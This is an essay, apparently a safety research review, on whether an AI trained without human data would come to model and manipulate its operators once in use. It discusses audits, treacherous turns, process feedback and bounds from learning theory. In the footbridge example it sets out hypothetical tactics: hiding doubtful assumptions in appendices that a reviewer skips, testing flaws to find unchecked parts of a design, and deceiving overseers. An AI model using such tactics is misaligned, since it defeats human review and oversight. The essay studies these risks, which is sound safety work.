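# Would an AI trained without human data learn about people once it is in use?

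## The proposal to train without human data, and the question it leaves open

Most of today's leading AI systems began as language models, programs that learn to predict text written by people, including much of the public internet. From that text they learn grammar and facts, but also a good deal about what people want, what they believe and what persuades them. In a small body of work, AI safety researchers ask whether a capable system could do without that knowledge. Its developers would train it on mathematics, physics or computer-generated worlds, so when it was first put to use it would know a great deal about proofs or materials and next to nothing about people. The researchers reason that a system with no understanding of people would find it hard to deceive or manipulate them.

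People who use an AI trained without human data will still give it tasks, reply to its answers and grade its work, and all of this carries information about them. Nobody yet knows whether the AI would remain ignorant of people after such use, and much of the proposal's value depends on the answer.

### Why a designer would leave people out

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) set out the case in *Thoughts on Human Models*. They were writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people across most intellectual work. Much safety research, they observed, has such a system learn what to do indirectly, by building a model from people's stated preferences, behaviour or approval and acting on it. They call these models "human models", a term that also covers models that imitate other aspects of human thought or behaviour. Human models capture the procedures people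 use to judge whether they have got what they want, such as approving a plan that looks good after a short inspection, rather than what people actually want on reflection. One of their examples is a program that predicts very accurately whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome.

Kumar and Garrabrant's first worry concerns audits. Suppose an AGI designs the mass transit system for a new city. Before trusting it, its owners run it in isolation on data for an invented city, then on stranger invented cities, and examine the designs, along with the metrics and arguments it supplies in their favour. Everything looks reasonable. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that how much this should reassure the owners depends on whether the system models people. Without such modelling, a design probably looks good because it is good, but a system that models people may produce designs that look good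 partly because they match what inspectors like. In their terms, human modelling raises the mutual information (how much one quantity tells you about another) between the system's outputs and the human judgement that is supposed to check them, which makes the audit less independent.

Bayes's rule can illustrate the size of the effect with invented figures. Suppose half of all candidate designs are good, and inspectors approve nine in ten good designs and one in ten bad ones. An approved design is then good with probability 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. If the system learns to make bad designs presentable, so that inspectors approve eight in ten of them, the probability falls to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.40), or about 53%. The inspectors still recognise good designs as well as before, but their approval now barely raises the probability that a design is good above the initial 50%.

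Leaving out human models does not fully solve this problem. Owners who reject flawed designs and debug the system until its designs pass are still selecting for whatever passes. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation and consider it weaker than the pressure from a system that models its judges, which can tailor every output to them. Outer-loop optimisation deserves more attention once a system is in use, because the rejecting and correcting may then go on for years.

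Their second worry is that even developers with a sound theory of safe AI might implement it badly, and that a faulty system does more harm if its behaviour depends on knowledge of people. If a bug flips the sign of the objective, the result is less harmful when the objective concerns puzzles than when it concerns human welfare. This worry also covers manipulation, since a system with a good psychological model of its overseers can more easily hide activity from them, find a loophole they have missed or persuade one of them. The essay describes human modelling as "very close to human manipulation in design space". Kumar and Garrabrant add some lesser concerns, including that a detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer.

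They therefore suggested training AI in procedurally generated environments, which are virtual worlds that a program builds from rules and random numbers. An AI trained this way, they wrote, seems much less likely to develop human models than one that learns from human text and video. The comparison covers only training, and they concede that even abstract tasks reveal something about the people who set them. They also thought that designers should decide early whether to model people, and then do it either very well or not at all. A system that starts out ignorant of people and learns about them in use would fit neither policy, because it would have a model of people that nobody had designed or tested.

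*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes the most concrete version of the idea, "STEM AI". Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would use transparency tools, which inspect what a network computes internally, to make sure that the model is not reasoning about anything outside these problems. Hubinger expected such a model to be much less able to trick people. He also hoped that if the model did not learn to model humans, it would be easier to keep it from becoming an agent with its own aims, because modelling an agent tends to make a system more agent-like.

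He did not claim the scheme was safe by construction, because he thought the best STEM AIs, if pushed to the limit of performance, would probably acquire instrumental goals (sub-goals that serve almost any larger aim) that set them against people. A model that considered only its sandbox might also build other models that considered the world outside it. STEM AIs could bring enormous economic gains and cures for major illnesses through work on protein folding or nanotechnology. But they could not help with alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, because their safety guarantee comes from not thinking about humans.

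On that account, the guarantee no longer holds once a STEM AI has worked out how its operators think, whatever its training data contained. The transparency tools might detect the change if someone keeps running them after release. Two other safety researchers, Rohin Shah and Paul Christiano, have questioned whether the AI would stay ignorant of people and whether that ignorance is worth seeking.

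### Terms and a running example

For a system in use, a broader definition of "human model" than Kumar and Garrabrant's is more helpful. It covers whatever in the system's weights or running state lets the system predict what people believe, want or do. The weights are the numerical parameters that training adjusts. The running state is what the system holds while it works, such as its current input and any notes it has saved. A rough expectation about a single reviewer therefore counts as a human model, whether or not any designer intended it.

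Human-free training means training on data, tasks and rewards that contain no records of human behaviour. These come from programs or from self-play, in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself. The training still reflects its designers, who choose the axioms, the simulator and the scoring rule. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess, shogi and Go by self-play, is close to a pure example. People invented the rules of those games, but AlphaZero did not learn from any games played by people.

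An engineering team might acquire a system trained only on machine-generated theorems and simulated structures, and ask it to design a footbridge. The system can't understand English, so the team would write the request in a formal specification language used in its training. The system would return a design and a proof that the bridge will stand. The engineers would be its operators, the people who run, instruct or evaluate a deployed system.

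Information about people can reach this system through three deployment channels:

- Interaction is the exchange itself, including the order of the requests, the corrections and the hours at which the team goes quiet.
- Feedback is the team's verdict on each design, perhaps a score or a bare rejection.
- Task inputs are the contents of the job. The specification fixes a handrail height, a step size and a limit on how far the deck may sway. Those numbers make sense only for a bridge that carries bodies of a certain size with a limited tolerance for wobbling.

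The system can retain what it receives in two ways. With in-context learning, the current input changes what a model predicts or does, while the weights stay the same. After eleven rejected drafts, the twelfth may look different because the record of the eleven is part of the input, and if the team clears the record, the effect disappears. A weight update stores the lesson in the parameters, so it persists after the input is gone. In a footnote to *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton treat both as ways for an agent to adapt from experience.

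The difference affects how to undo the learning. A deployment-time information control restricts what a system in use receives, remembers or can ask for, in order to limit what it learns about people. The bluntest is a reset, which deletes everything the system has taken in since a fixed starting state. If the footbridge system has only learned in context, wiping its records is enough, but if its weights have changed, the team has to restore an old copy of them.

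How quickly the system learns about its operators will depend on its prior, the expectations it brings to new data, which here come from training. A system that learned by self-play has faced opponents throughout training, so it may have a generic agent model, meaning knowledge of how goal-directed agents behave in general but not of humans in particular. A system trained only on theorems may have no such model. Given the same eleven rejections, the self-play system can readily explain them as the actions of an agent with goals, while the theorem prover might treat them as noise in its scoring rule.

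"Learning about people" could also mean several things. The footbridge system might learn that agents exist outside its task, since the physics of bridges doesn't explain why its designs are rejected. It might learn general facts about humans, such as how much they weigh or how much sway they will tolerate. It might learn facts about these particular operators, such as that one reviewer rejects any design with more than a dozen kinds of part and another reads only the summary. And it might learn how to influence them, for example by putting a doubtful assumption in an appendix that the second reviewer never opens.

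The system might not learn these things in that order. It could learn the limit on parts as a regularity in the data, with no notion that the limit comes from a person. If the team's approvals drive weight updates, the system could even learn to bury its doubtful assumptions without representing a reader at all, because designs that did so scored better. Kumar and Garrabrant's outer-loop pressure would then be acting inside the system. That is a problem for the safety argument, which relies on manipulation being hard for anything that does not understand people. Deliberate, flexible manipulation probably needs such understanding, but a habit that happens to exploit one reviewer may not.

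### Who is trying to build such a system

The leading models of 2026 are large language models, which Silver and Sutton describe as trained on massive amounts of human-generated data and then fine-tuned on expert examples and human preferences. A model trained this way already knows about people. The question is therefore about systems trained without human data, which so far exist only in narrow forms such as game-playing programs.

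Some researchers do want to build a general one, for reasons that have little to do with safety. Silver and Sutton argue that in mathematics, coding and science, the supply of human data that can still improve a strong system is running out, and that imitation alone probably cannot take a system beyond human ability. They want agents to learn mostly from experience through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in pursuit of a reward. Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on game-playing systems, left to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, the largest seed investment ever made in Europe.

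Ineffable's plan sounds close to training without human data. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by one of its main investors, says the company will use reinforcement learning "from a clean base", with no pre-training and no human data. This is an investor's account of what Ineffable intends to do, and there is no system to examine yet. FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?* gives a median forecast of early 2028 for the first public result, most likely from games or simulated environments.

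If the published vision is a guide, such a system would soon interact with people. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*, Silver and Sutton's agents would keep adapting to their surroundings for months or years, whereas most current models are trained once and then released. Those surroundings would include people. Silver and Sutton remark that a dog learns entirely from experience, and that human interaction is part of its experience. In their examples, users report whether a cake tasted good or how bad a headache is, and the agent learns from the reports. A health assistant's internal model of the world predicts the user's heart rate and what the user will say. The agent would therefore acquire a model of a human in deployment, by design.

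Silver and Sutton list a similar ability as a safety benefit, because an agent that can recognise human concern or distress can change its behaviour in response. By Kumar and Garrabrant's argument, the same ability is a hazard, because an agent that can tell what troubles people can also learn what to hide from them. Both points can be true of one agent, but a developer cannot claim both this benefit and the protection that comes from an agent's ignorance of people.

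Sutton has co-founded a second venture, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed, to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports that Sutton and Javed consider synthetic data "a big mistake" and hypothesize that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator. If they are right, a generated world like the one Kumar and Garrabrant had in mind would be a poor place to train a capable system, and developers would have a strong commercial motive to move the learning into the real world early.

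Some methods described as using "zero data" don't count as training without human data. In Absolute Zero, a method published in 2025, a language model writes its own coding problems and learns from a program that checks its answers, but the model has already been trained on human text. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* explains that AlphaProof, DeepMind's medal-winning system for the International Mathematical Olympiad, combines a pre-trained language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. Silver and Sutton write that AlphaProof started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more. Training is human-free only if nothing in the system's history could have taught it about people, so a system built on a pre-trained language model doesn't qualify, however many proofs it generates.

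### What kinds of evidence there are

No published experiment appears to have put a capable AI trained without human data to work among people and measured what it learned about them. The evidence is indirect, and much of it comes from two kinds of system. Some know nothing about people but are small and confined to narrow environments, so their results may understate how much a capable system would learn. Others are capable but learned from human text. Their results may overstate it, because they can recognise from a few words what a system trained without human data would have to work out from scratch.

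| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | Which routes to a human model are open in principle | Gives no speeds or amounts |
| Learning theory | How little data an ideal learner would need | Real systems are far from ideal |
| Sequence models (networks that predict the next item in a series) trained on generated data | Whether skills from generated data carry over to human data, or speed up later learning from it | Predicting human text is some way from understanding an operator |
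| Agents trained without human data, then paired with people | Whether such agents cope with, or adapt to, real partners | The shared tasks are mostly simple games |
| Knowledge withheld from training and supplied in the prompt | Whether a model can use in context what its weights lack | The models already know much else about people |
| Observation of systems in use | How much requests, feedback and tasks reveal about people | The systems observed learned from human text |

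## Arguments about whether ignorance of people would last

No experiment has directly tested whether a system's ignorance of people would last, so researchers have relied on argument. In a recorded 2021 conversation with Scott Garrabrant, Rohin Shah, then at DeepMind, gave the central argument that it would not last. Garrabrant had written *Thoughts on Human Models* with Ramana Kumar.

In a treacherous turn, an AI behaves well while its overseers can still stop it and acts against them once they can't. Shah wrote that a STEM AI might seem safe because an AI needs a model of its overseers to succeed at this, and a STEM AI lacks one. But Shah added that a system with goals may seek more resources, which gives it a reason to learn about the outside world, including people. It might learn about them very quickly and then carry out the turn.

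His argument has four premises:

1. The system has goals that more knowledge of people would serve.
2. Deployment carries information about people.
3. The system can extract that information quickly.
4. What it extracts is enough to act on, for instance by deceiving its operators.

If all four are true, ignorance at release protects the operators only for a time. Shah mostly accepted that ignorance would protect the operators of a system somewhat smarter than people, but he rejected the idea in the limit of unbounded intelligence. He said that a STEM AI scaled up that far would scare him much more than a system trained under close human oversight, which might at least have learned to try to help. Neither he nor Garrabrant claimed to know how far above human ability the protection would fail.

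The premises about deployment, speed and sufficiency are empirical and may hold for some systems or workplaces but not others. The premise about goals is partly conceptual, because researchers disagree about what it means for a trained network to have a goal.

### Goals that knowledge of people would serve

This premise usually rests on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis that almost any final goal gives a system instrumental goals, such as gaining resources. Hubinger's prediction about the best STEM AIs relied on the same idea. Shah was more guarded and treated such goals as something to worry about rather than assume.

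Whether an AI stays ignorant of people depends largely on what it is trying to achieve. If the footbridge system only searches for the best design under a given specification, facts about its reviewers are useful only if they help with that design. If it tries to win as many approvals as it can over the next ten years, those facts are valuable. Safety researchers have also proposed question-answering systems that choose each answer as if nobody would read it. A system that really worked that way would gain nothing by influencing its readers, however much it knew about them.

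In February 2021, Shah expressed further doubts about such incentives in an exchange with Garrabrant in the comments under *2019 review voting results*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He could perhaps see an incentive to manipulate people in a superintelligence that maximises a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes), but not in other pictures of how AI might work. He wrote that, in a broad enough sense, there is always an incentive to manipulate the source of feedback, but that it doesn't matter in practice because training never triggers it. He was less sure of this when the feedback comes from actual people. Garrabrant replied that training a system to predict people across a wide range of inputs gives it an incentive to learn how to manipulate them, because the two tasks are so similar.

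Shah's point is strongest for a system that stops learning at release. If the operators' verdicts keep updating the weights, training continues during deployment and rewards whatever gets designs approved. The system could then acquire a model of people even if it had no goals beyond its task, because predicting its reviewers would help it produce fewer designs that they reject. Whether it has broader goals therefore matters less for whether it learns about people than for what it does with that knowledge.

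Hubinger warned that a sandboxed model may build other models that look outside the sandbox. In a footnote, he connected this to a wider problem with meta-learning, in which a model searches for other models or ways of learning. Developers may have a safety guarantee for the original model, but they have no general way to extend it to whatever that model finds. Hubinger considered this a problem for every scheme that tries to control what a trained model aims at, but "particularly pernicious" for STEM AI.

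The reason is probably that STEM AI's guarantee concerns what the model thinks about. Suppose the footbridge system has a record of loads on existing bridges and fits a small predictor to it. The main system might treat this as ordinary curve-fitting, while the predictor comes to represent when people cross and how they bunch together. Inspecting only the main system would miss this. Hubinger saw two possible remedies. Developers could try to prevent the model from running any internal search for ways to meet an objective, or they could ensure that every such search is myopic, meaning roughly that it ignores the longer-term consequences of its output.

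Researchers could test part of this premise by giving an agent trained without human data a limited number of queries, which it could use to ask about its task or its evaluator. If it asked about the evaluator only when the answer improved its current score, that would suggest that knowledge of people is a by-product of the work. If it kept asking about the evaluator without that benefit, that would be evidence for the stronger claim in Shah's argument, although the behavior might also come from a general habit of exploration.

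### What deployment reveals

This premise has the most support, some of it from people who favour leaving human models out. Kumar and Garrabrant made their concession about abstract tasks under the heading "Implicit Human Models", and added that puzzles reveal more about their designers if the designers chose them to represent problems people care about. A transit system is hard to specify without referring to the people who will use it.

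A similar doubt arises for AI systems that would do mathematics on their own. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) asks how an experiment designed by humans could escape its designers' concepts. It also asks how anyone could tell whether truly isolated artificial communities were studying the same subjects as human mathematicians, or mathematics at all. Developers of a STEM AI face the same difficulty, because removing human traces from a problem set may also make the answers harder for people to recognise or use.

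Isolating an AI in deployment also conflicts with making it useful. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, notes that a boxed AI (one with as little contact with the outside world as possible) must still interact with the world to be useful, and that small interactions are hard to eliminate.

In 2019, commenting on Kumar and Garrabrant's essay, Shah described the tension between usefulness and ignorance of people in terms of information. An AI could behave in a vast number of ways, and each bit of information about what people want halves the possibilities. Ten bits leave about one behaviour in a thousand, and twenty leave about one in a million. On this account, the most useful systems are those that obtain the most bits and interpret them correctly. But a system with that many bits understands people very well, even if nobody gave it an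 explicit model of them. Developers who keep the number low to preserve the system's ignorance also limit its usefulness.

Still, information about what people want from a bridge doesn't necessarily help a system fool the people who inspect it. A load limit rules out most possible designs but gives the system almost no information about its reviewers' habits. In the 2021 written exchange, Shah himself described a spectrum of how much incentive a system has to predict people in general, with sales and marketing near the top. He said an AI trained to make better transistors would mostly learn about transistors, or perhaps about how people think about transistors, even with a person in the loop.

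He didn't think any system could reach the bottom of the spectrum, where thinking about people is no help at all, because even the fact that humans decided to build the system is probably useful to it. But he thought the task largely determines where a system falls on the spectrum, and in the recorded conversation he began by saying that the task mattered more than the source of the feedback.

Garrabrant persuaded Shah to qualify this. Feedback on results concerns only the finished product, such as whether the footbridge stands up in a simulator, and a program can supply it. Feedback on process concerns how the system reached its answer. A reviewer might mark one step of the derivation as sound, another as needlessly obscure and a third as suspicious. Garrabrant argued that feedback on process brings in much of what is distinctive about people even when the task does not. Shah agreed. He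 reasoned that nobody has a correct standard for judging reasoning that is independent of human habits of thought, so comments on reasoning will contain a good deal of information about the person making them.

Both men accepted the point provisionally. Shah guessed that process feedback might multiply the information about humans by ten for a physics task, a number he said he had made up. For sales or marketing, he suggested an increase of around 1%, because the task is already full of information about people. The figures are only illustrative, but they imply that process feedback reduces an AI's ignorance of people most in the fields where a STEM AI would work.

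Developers have good reasons to give such feedback anyway, since it lets them correct bad reasoning before it produces a bad result. Without it, a system has to discover how to reason by something like an evolutionary search, and its methods may be alien and hard to follow. Garrabrant thought this risk and the risk from human models were different in kind, and he wasn't confident which was greater. If the footbridge team gives the system only a pass or a fail from the simulator, the system learns little about the team, but the team is less likely to catch an argument that works only in the simulator.

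Paul Christiano, the other researcher who has questioned the value of this ignorance, identified two more ways information about people could reach an AI in a 2021 post. He was concerned that a system trained to answer questions honestly might instead learn to predict what a human would say. If people grade the answers, honesty and prediction can earn the same score until the people are mistaken. Hiding information about humans might make prediction too difficult and lead the system to answer honestly again.

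One source of leaks is the things people make, which reveal something about how people reason and which concepts come naturally to them. The footbridge system, for example, might learn from drawings of older bridges that their builders divided every structure into the same few kinds of part. Christiano thought that in practice some information would inevitably get through this way, and that the system could reuse it to predict answers. He allowed that moderate leakage might be harmless, but it would make him quite uncomfortable, partly because the system might settle on a strategy somewhere between giving honest answers and giving predicted ones.

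A system can also learn about people from the training itself. To answer a question in terms that people understand, it has to translate its own picture of the world into theirs, and every graded answer is an example of a correct translation. Christiano argued that this already provides enough information to infer how people see the world, so hiding other facts about them can't prevent the system from learning it. If the footbridge team asks whether a storm would damage each design and corrects the replies, the system could learn which deformations the engineers count as damage, and perhaps also which ones they fail to notice.

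Deployment carries some information about people, but the amount would have to be measured. Researchers could take the records of a system in use, remove everything written in ordinary language, and train a separate program to guess facts about the operators from what remained. The program's accuracy would set a minimum for the information in the records, because a better program might find more. It would not show that the system itself had found the same facts.

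### How quickly the system could learn

Bostrom's book contains an early version of this premise. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 13*, limiting an AI's information is one way to limit its abilities, but a strong AI may infer a great deal from what looks like very little. Shah likewise said that a system might learn about people very quickly. Neither claim includes a rate of learning, and even when records contain a fact, a system may be far from able to recover it.

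A handrail's height could be chosen to suit humans or robots of about the same size, or it could be an arbitrary number in a test problem. To settle on one of these explanations, the AI needs further evidence, and it must also have considered that explanation. An ideal learner that starts with every possible explanation can do this more readily than a real network whose habits were formed by training on theorems.

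Christiano's third objection concerns how this speed would change over time. He was wary of any safety method that depends on hiding a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated machine-learning system. Security engineers call a similar practice "security through obscurity", which means relying on attackers not to find out how a defence works. They prefer a defence that stays strong even when the attacker knows everything about it except a secret key, which they can replace or lengthen.

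Facts about people make a poor secret key because operators can't change how human attention or memory works once a system has understood it. Christiano contrasted concealing such facts with another way to keep a system from predicting its training process, which is to include additional AI systems in that process. The complexity they add could grow as AI improves, so this defence might keep pace with the system it is meant to confuse. Concealing facts about human nature can't be scaled up in the same way.

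The objection is serious for any system in long use. The footbridge system might learn nothing about people from three years of rejected drafts, but a more capable version given the same records might find patterns in them within a day. A test of the original system could therefore understate what its successor would learn from those records, even if the operators had stopped giving feedback.

Christiano preferred methods that would still work if the AI understood both people and its own training, but he said he might return to hiding information about people if other approaches reached dead ends. Hiding that information did defeat the particular arguments he had recently made for why honest answers are hard to train.

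To test the premise, researchers could count how many interactions a system needs before it predicts an operator's next decision better than a simple baseline, such as always guessing the most common decision, and then repeat the test with more capable systems. If the number of interactions hardly fell as ability rose, Shah's limiting case might be a long way off. If it fell sharply, even a modest upgrade could remove most of the protection. The systems would have to be ignorant of people at the start, which rules out language models trained on human text.

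### Whether what it learns is enough to act on

Knowing something about people differs from being able to manipulate them, but Shah and Garrabrant agreed that the two are close, in that many of the skills needed to predict people also help in manipulating them. It is less clear how close they are for a system that knows only a little about people.

The kind of information may matter more than the amount. The footbridge system could learn the average weight, height and walking speed of every age group without learning how to get a bad design approved. For that, it might be enough to learn that one reviewer reads only the summary. This makes it difficult to set a safe limit on information in bits, because a few bits could help a deceptive system more than thousands of others.

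In the public discussion after the 2021 conversation, an audience member suggested that a system might not need any facts about humans in particular. He asked on which side of the line Garrabrant would put reasoning about decision theory, the study of how agents should choose. An AI that understood agents in general might manipulate people without knowing they were human, and it could attack whoever was running its sandbox, as long as they were an agent.

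In the footbridge case, for example, a system with a generic agent model could treat the rejections as the choices of some agent with an aim and limited time. It could put a flaw in a different place in each draft and see which drafts the agent rejected, until it knew which parts of a design the agent never checks. It could do this without knowing that the agent had a body or a boss.

But the method requires failed attempts, and the reviewers would see them. Ten drafts with ten different flaws ought to alarm a careful team. A system that already understood people could guess that a tired reader skips appendices, and might succeed on the first try. So generic knowledge of agents seems enough to exploit inattentive operators slowly, but it is less convincing as a basis for Shah's treacherous turn, which the system has to get right before anyone reacts. An attack on the sandbox's software could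 be an exception, because it might not require any understanding of psychology.

Garrabrant answered that thinking about agents in general was already scary, though less so than thinking about humans. He was more troubled by the possibility that powerful reasoning always involves some thinking about agents. For example, a system that works out how to divide its computing effort among problems is acting a little like an agent. If no system can solve the hardest scientific problems without thinking about agents, then forbidding such thoughts would also prevent the system from solving the problems it was built for. He said he was very uncertain which parts of agency, if any, powerful reasoning requires.

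Shah agreed that anyone trying to exclude the reasoning behind a treacherous turn should probably exclude reasoning about agents in general. That would be a reason to train on theorems alone rather than through self-play.

Testing this premise directly would require systems to try to influence people. Researchers could recruit volunteers to review designs and compare three systems: one with no model of agents, one trained only by self-play, and one trained by self-play that also had a record of the volunteers' past decisions. They would count how often each system got a flawed design approved and how many tries it took. If the system trained only by self-play did no better than the one with no model of agents, there would be much less reason to worry about generic knowledge, at least for systems of that ability.

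### How long the protection has to last

Even if all four premises are true, ignorance might last long enough to be useful. When Shah brought up the limiting case of unbounded intelligence, Garrabrant replied that he didn't want anyone to rely on this plan forever. At some point people will want AI to help bring about a future that reflects human values, and a system that knows nothing about humans can't do that. He saw the plan as a way to put off the problem. Shah said he was fine with that, though it left him a little worried.

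Garrabrant had in mind a technical job that would make a safer approach possible. In the written exchange, he gave a deliberately unrealistic example in which an AI without human models draws up plans to turn Jupiter into a computer. People would then use the computer to run something safe that present machines are too weak to run. The example is useful because the AI's work ends, and after that nobody needs it to remain ignorant of people.

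In his 2019 comments, Shah doubted that developers would accept such a limit. The plan helps only if they hold off on building the most useful systems until they have solved the problems with human models. He thought this would require either very strong global coordination or a single developer so far ahead that it could wait without losing its lead. A commercial product that learns from its customers for years meets neither condition, and its need to stay ignorant of people has no natural end.

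Garrabrant's other reply was about oversight, and by 2021 he considered it his strongest reason for avoiding human models. He thought it very hard to draw a nuanced line between good and bad behaviour, but overseers only need a boundary that excludes all the bad behaviour and allows enough good behaviour to be useful. "Think about transistors, and don't think about people at all" might be such a boundary. In conversation he guessed that twenty years of serious work might produce tools for telling whether a very capable system was thinking about physics or about humans. He saw no hope of tools for telling whether a system thinking about humans was trying to help or manipulate them.

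Another participant in the written exchange suggested that the broad boundary might be easier to enforce because an overseer is more likely to notice a system trying to trick the judge when its subject doesn't involve people. In such a subject, trying to trick the judge looks quite different from trying to master the subject, whereas in dealing with people there is no sharp line between honest explanation and manipulative persuasion.

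This reply partly answers the argument that the protection is only temporary, since overseers who could see the system forming a model of people could stop it before it acted. They would also have to be careful how they used a warning. Inspecting the system's internals reveals nothing new to it if the team keeps the results from it, but using each warning as a training signal gives the system process feedback and may teach it to model people in ways that the tools can't detect.

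Shah was more optimistic than Garrabrant about overseeing systems that model people, so the cruder boundary appealed to him less. After the conversation he was slightly more interested in avoiding human models, but he still would not have put resources into it. He favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

Deployment also makes Garrabrant's boundary harder to enforce. An AI that designs footbridges has to know how much people weigh and how they react when a deck sways, so it could not do its job under a complete ban on thinking about people. Its overseers would have to permit thoughts about pedestrians and forbid thoughts about reviewers, so a tool that could detect only whether the system was thinking about people would no longer be enough.

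## How much data an ideal learner would need

Learning theory gives a rate for the quick learning Bostrom and Shah had in mind, at least for an ideal learner. Such a learner considers every explanation on its list, updates its confidence in each by Bayes's rule, and has all the computing power it needs. Real systems fall well short of this ideal, so the figures mainly show how little data could be enough, given what the learner expected at the start.

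### What a low starting weight costs

Suppose the footbridge system must predict each of a reviewer's verdicts before seeing it. It has a list of possible models of the reviewer, each of which assigns a probability to any sequence of verdicts. It gives each model a starting weight, with the weights summing to one, and predicts with the weighted average of their probabilities. Statisticians call this average a Bayes mixture.

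Log loss measures how well the system predicts. If the system gave probability p to the actual verdict, it loses log2(1/p) bits. It loses one bit if p was 1/2, two bits if p was 1/4, and nothing if p was 1. The losses over a whole record of verdicts x add up to log2(1/ξ(x)), where ξ(x) is the probability that the mixture assigned to the record.

Let μ be the true model of the reviewer and w its starting weight. The mixture is a sum of terms, one of which is w × μ(x), and no term is negative. Therefore

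ξ(x) ≥ w × μ(x)

and, taking logarithms,

log2(1/ξ(x)) ≤ log2(1/μ(x)) + log2(1/w).

The left side is the system's total loss. The first term on the right is what it would have lost by predicting with the true model from the start, which isn't zero because even the true model can't fully predict a partly random reviewer. Not starting with the true model therefore adds at most log2(1/w) bits to the total loss, however long the record, or ten bits for a starting weight of 1 in 1,024.

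*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) uses this inequality to prove that the mixture's predictions converge on those of the true model. The proof doesn't require the observations to be independent or the source to stay the same over time. It can therefore apply to people, who tire and change their minds, as long as some model on the list describes how they change.

By Bayes's rule, the system's weight on the true model after the record x is w × μ(x)/ξ(x). The number of bits it has lost to ignorance therefore equals the number of times that weight has doubled. Going from 1 in 1,024 to near certainty takes about ten doublings, which must come from evidence in the record.

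The bound does not determine when the losses occur. If a human reviewer and an automatic checker would give the same verdicts, the system loses nothing by not knowing which one produced them. The bound also gives no guarantee if the true explanation starts with a weight of zero, because no amount of evidence can raise that weight.

### Weights from program length

Someone still has to choose the weights. In the 1960s, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a list containing every model that a computer program can express. In Solomonoff induction, a model's weight is roughly 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simpler models get more weight. Since log2(1/2^−K) is K, not knowing the true model at the start adds at most roughly K bits to the learner's total prediction error, where K is the length of the shortest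 program for the true model. This limit assumes only that the data come from some computable process, which *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes as a very weak assumption.

According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), the mixture's loss exceeds that of any rival program by at most the length of that program on the chosen machine. That length depends on the machine's programming language. A model of the footbridge team's second reviewer is very short in a language with a built-in command for "reader who skips appendices", but longer in a language of axioms and lemmas, where the program has to construct that reader from scratch.

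For an ideal learner, leaving human data out of training has much the same effect as choosing the language of axioms. The programs that describe people become longer and start with less weight, but their weight never reaches zero. A single input can undo much of this effect. For example, a manual on how structural engineers review designs would serve the same purpose as the built-in command, if the system could read it.

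### Twenty bits and a million bits

Two cases, both with invented inputs, illustrate how the amount of data depends on what the system has to learn.

In the first case, the footbridge system starts with a list of 2^20 operator types, about a million, that includes the right one. It gives each type an equal weight of 2^−20, so identifying the right one takes 20 bits. If each answer from the operator provides 0.2 bits about the type, the system needs at least 100 answers on average. A team that reviews five drafts a working day would supply these in four weeks.

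The figure of 0.2 bits is an assumption, but a reasonable one. A yes-or-no answer carries a full bit only if the system considers both answers equally likely and the answer depends only on the operator's type. If haste or mood leads the operator to depart from type in a little under a quarter of answers, an answer that would otherwise carry a full bit carries about 0.2 bits. An answer that the system can already predict with 97% confidence also carries at most about 0.2 bits. The true number of answers needed would probably exceed 100, because later answers partly repeat what earlier ones revealed.

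The second case is a detailed model of how people behave. Nobody knows how many bits it would take to write down, but this estimate assumes a million. An ideal learner would then need at least a million informative bits to identify the model. If the operators write in English, and English carries about one bit a character, a 200-word message of 1,200 characters with spaces carries about 1,200 bits. A million bits would take roughly 830 messages, which the operators would send in twelve weeks at ten a day.

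Verdicts are a much slower source of information. At 0.2 bits each, the same million bits would take five million verdicts, or about 4,000 years of work at five drafts a day. The figure of 830 messages is an optimistic minimum because it assumes that every bit helps describe people, and much of the text would describe bridges. The footbridge system would also have to learn English first.

### Why a crude model needs far less

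The system can predict its operators usefully before it finds the full model. The inequality above holds for every model on the list, true or false. If a rough rule about the reviewer has starting weight v, the mixture's total loss exceeds the rule's by at most log2(1/v) bits. The system therefore comes to predict nearly as well as the best rough rule long before it has enough evidence to identify the true model. A similar principle guides the design of AI agents. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), a model needs to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose.

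One short rule is that a reviewer rejects any design with more than a dozen kinds of part. Suppose this takes 30 bits to state in the system's specification language, which already has terms for parts and counting. The main alternative explanation, that the verdicts are noise, takes almost no bits to state. If the rule predicts each verdict 0.2 bits better than noise does, it makes up the 30-bit difference after 150 verdicts. Learning a single yes-or-no fact, such as whether the reviewer reads appendices, could take as few as five verdicts, provided that each one carries 0.2 bits about that fact.

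Facts of this kind could help a flawed design pass review, so any limit on what the system learns would have to be based on the small figures rather than the million bits.

### What a few frames of a falling apple can show

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, made a well-known argument that a capable mind needs little data in his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*. In it, a human civilisation with an average IQ of 140 receives a message in flickering stars, at one bit a second. The first transmission lasts about a month and a half and contains 4,194,304 bits. Scientists work out from its repetitions that the bits form a grid. After years of study, one leading theory is that the grid shows objects in a five-dimensional space. Further grids arrive ten years apart and let physicists correct their equations.

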